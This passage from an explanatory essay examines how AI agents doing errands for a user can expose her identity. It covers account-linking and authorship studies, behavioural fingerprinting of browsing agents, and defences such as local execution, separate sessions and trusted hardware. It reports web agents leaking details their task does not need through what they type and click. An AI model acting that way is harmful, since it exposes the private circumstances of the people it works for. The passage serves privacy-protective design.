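Hiding among more accounts gives only limited protection against linking. Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, their method found 45.1 percent of the owners, while an older algorithm found 0.1 percent. When they increased the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90 percent precision fell only from 68.3 to 55.2 percent.

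The amount of shared information made more difference. When the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two accounts, they could link 3.1 percent of users who mentioned one film in both, but 48.1 percent of those who mentioned ten or more. Maria's agent should therefore avoid repeating facts. The pharmacy needs to know that the medicine must arrive by Monday evening, but not that she is flying to an interview on Tuesday.

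### What carries over to agents

People wrote most of the text in these experiments, whereas Maria's agent writes its own messages, which may hide her style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55 percent of about 15,000 confidential reviews of research papers and gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. But the models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of the published reviews that a detector had labelled as written by AI. Claude Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28 percent of the other published reviews.

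Having a model rewrite a person's text gave weaker protection because the subject matter remained. It reduced Opus 5.5's success on Reddit comments from 16.8 to 10.4 percent. An agent that polishes Maria's cover letter may therefore protect her less than one that writes a routine order from a few facts.

An agent's writing style can also reduce the number of agents it could be. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8 percent of texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Behaviour on a website can also reveal which product is being used. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test site. Some agents pasted text where others typed it, and some went to a button without moving the mouse. These habits distinguished the agents from people and from one another. *Whose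 Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behaviour with details of the network connection and identified six agents with 100 percent accuracy on the researchers' own site.

Neither study tried to identify the person using the agent. If one holder in 50 uses the same product as Maria, knowing the product narrows 100 possible holders to two. But the agent also hides Maria's own mouse movements and browsing habits, because it browses for her. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people in which such behaviour removed 78 to 85 percent of a user's anonymity within a minute.

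The facts an agent passes on are harder to disguise. *SPILLage* (2026) describes web agents that reveal details their task doesn't require through what they type and click. In one example, an agent shopping for a party scrolls through supplies for single mothers. A filter that removes personal details from text would miss this. Maria's agent could make the same mistake by opening the airline's page about refrigerated medicine in the same session as an otherwise anonymous fare search.

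None of these experiments compared the records that one person's agent left at two services, so it is unknown how well services could distinguish two customers of the same product, or how much an agent's memory of its user affects what it sends to each service. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), agents browsed ten websites according to fifteen invented personalities, and an observer could often infer the personality from encrypted traffic alone. This result is a hint, but it doesn't show how often people like Maria could be told apart, because real users of one product may differ less than characters invented to be different.

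Designers also need to repeat the test as models improve. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. Stored logs are exposed to later models, just as stored pseudonyms are exposed to quantum computers. Services can reduce the risk by deleting logs sooner, but then they have less evidence if a customer disputes an order.

### The platform sees every errand

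The operator that hosts Maria's agent carries out all three errands, so it doesn't need to match any records.

**Local execution** removes the host, but if the agent on Maria's laptop sends its prompts to a remote model, the model's provider can read almost everything a host would have seen. Running the model locally too prevents this but requires a powerful enough computer. Local execution may also make her errands easier for the services to link, because they now receive her home IP address and her own browser's details instead of those shared by a host's customers. Maria would need to add a relay and a standard browser to regain that protection.

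**Separate sessions** keep Maria's errands apart at the provider. She could use a different account for each one, or a proxy that removes her name and network address before forwarding her prompts. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise its users by comparing anonymous conversations with older ones stored under their names.

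| Conversations | Users the provider could have known | Users recognised in at least one conversation | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With coding agents | About 30 | 50–75% | At most 5% |
| With general chatbots | 500–1,500 | Up to 10% | At most 1% |

At these rates, the provider may also wrongly "recognise" up to 10 percent of people it has never seen. The conversations were short, with a median of 45 to 58 words from the user. Software that removed names or changed the writing style hardly reduced the risk, because one recognisable conversation is enough to identify someone. The small group of programmers can't represent users in general, but even the lower rate is poor for a service that sells anonymity.

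Separate sessions also make the agent less useful. The session that searches for flights doesn't have the interview deadline unless Maria enters it again. A proxy costs money, and its operator can read her prompts unless the system encrypts them for the provider.

**Trusted hardware** runs the model in a secure enclave that the operator can't read. Pham and colleagues note that this works only with certain models or providers and supports fewer functions, such as web search, than an ordinary proxy. Maria also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check which program is running. The agent must contact the airline from inside the enclave, so the operator can still see where its traffic goes and when. Computing directly on encrypted prompts would avoid relying on an enclave, but it still takes too much computation for normal use.

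Maria could limit the expense by protecting only the errands that need it. A small model on her laptop could renew the prescription, and trusted hardware could handle the job applications. A hosted sub-agent could search for flights, knowing only the cities, the latest arrival time and the price limit. She would have to maintain three arrangements, and her laptop would have to check the airline's rules on refrigerated medicine, because asking the sub-agent would tell its host about the medicine.
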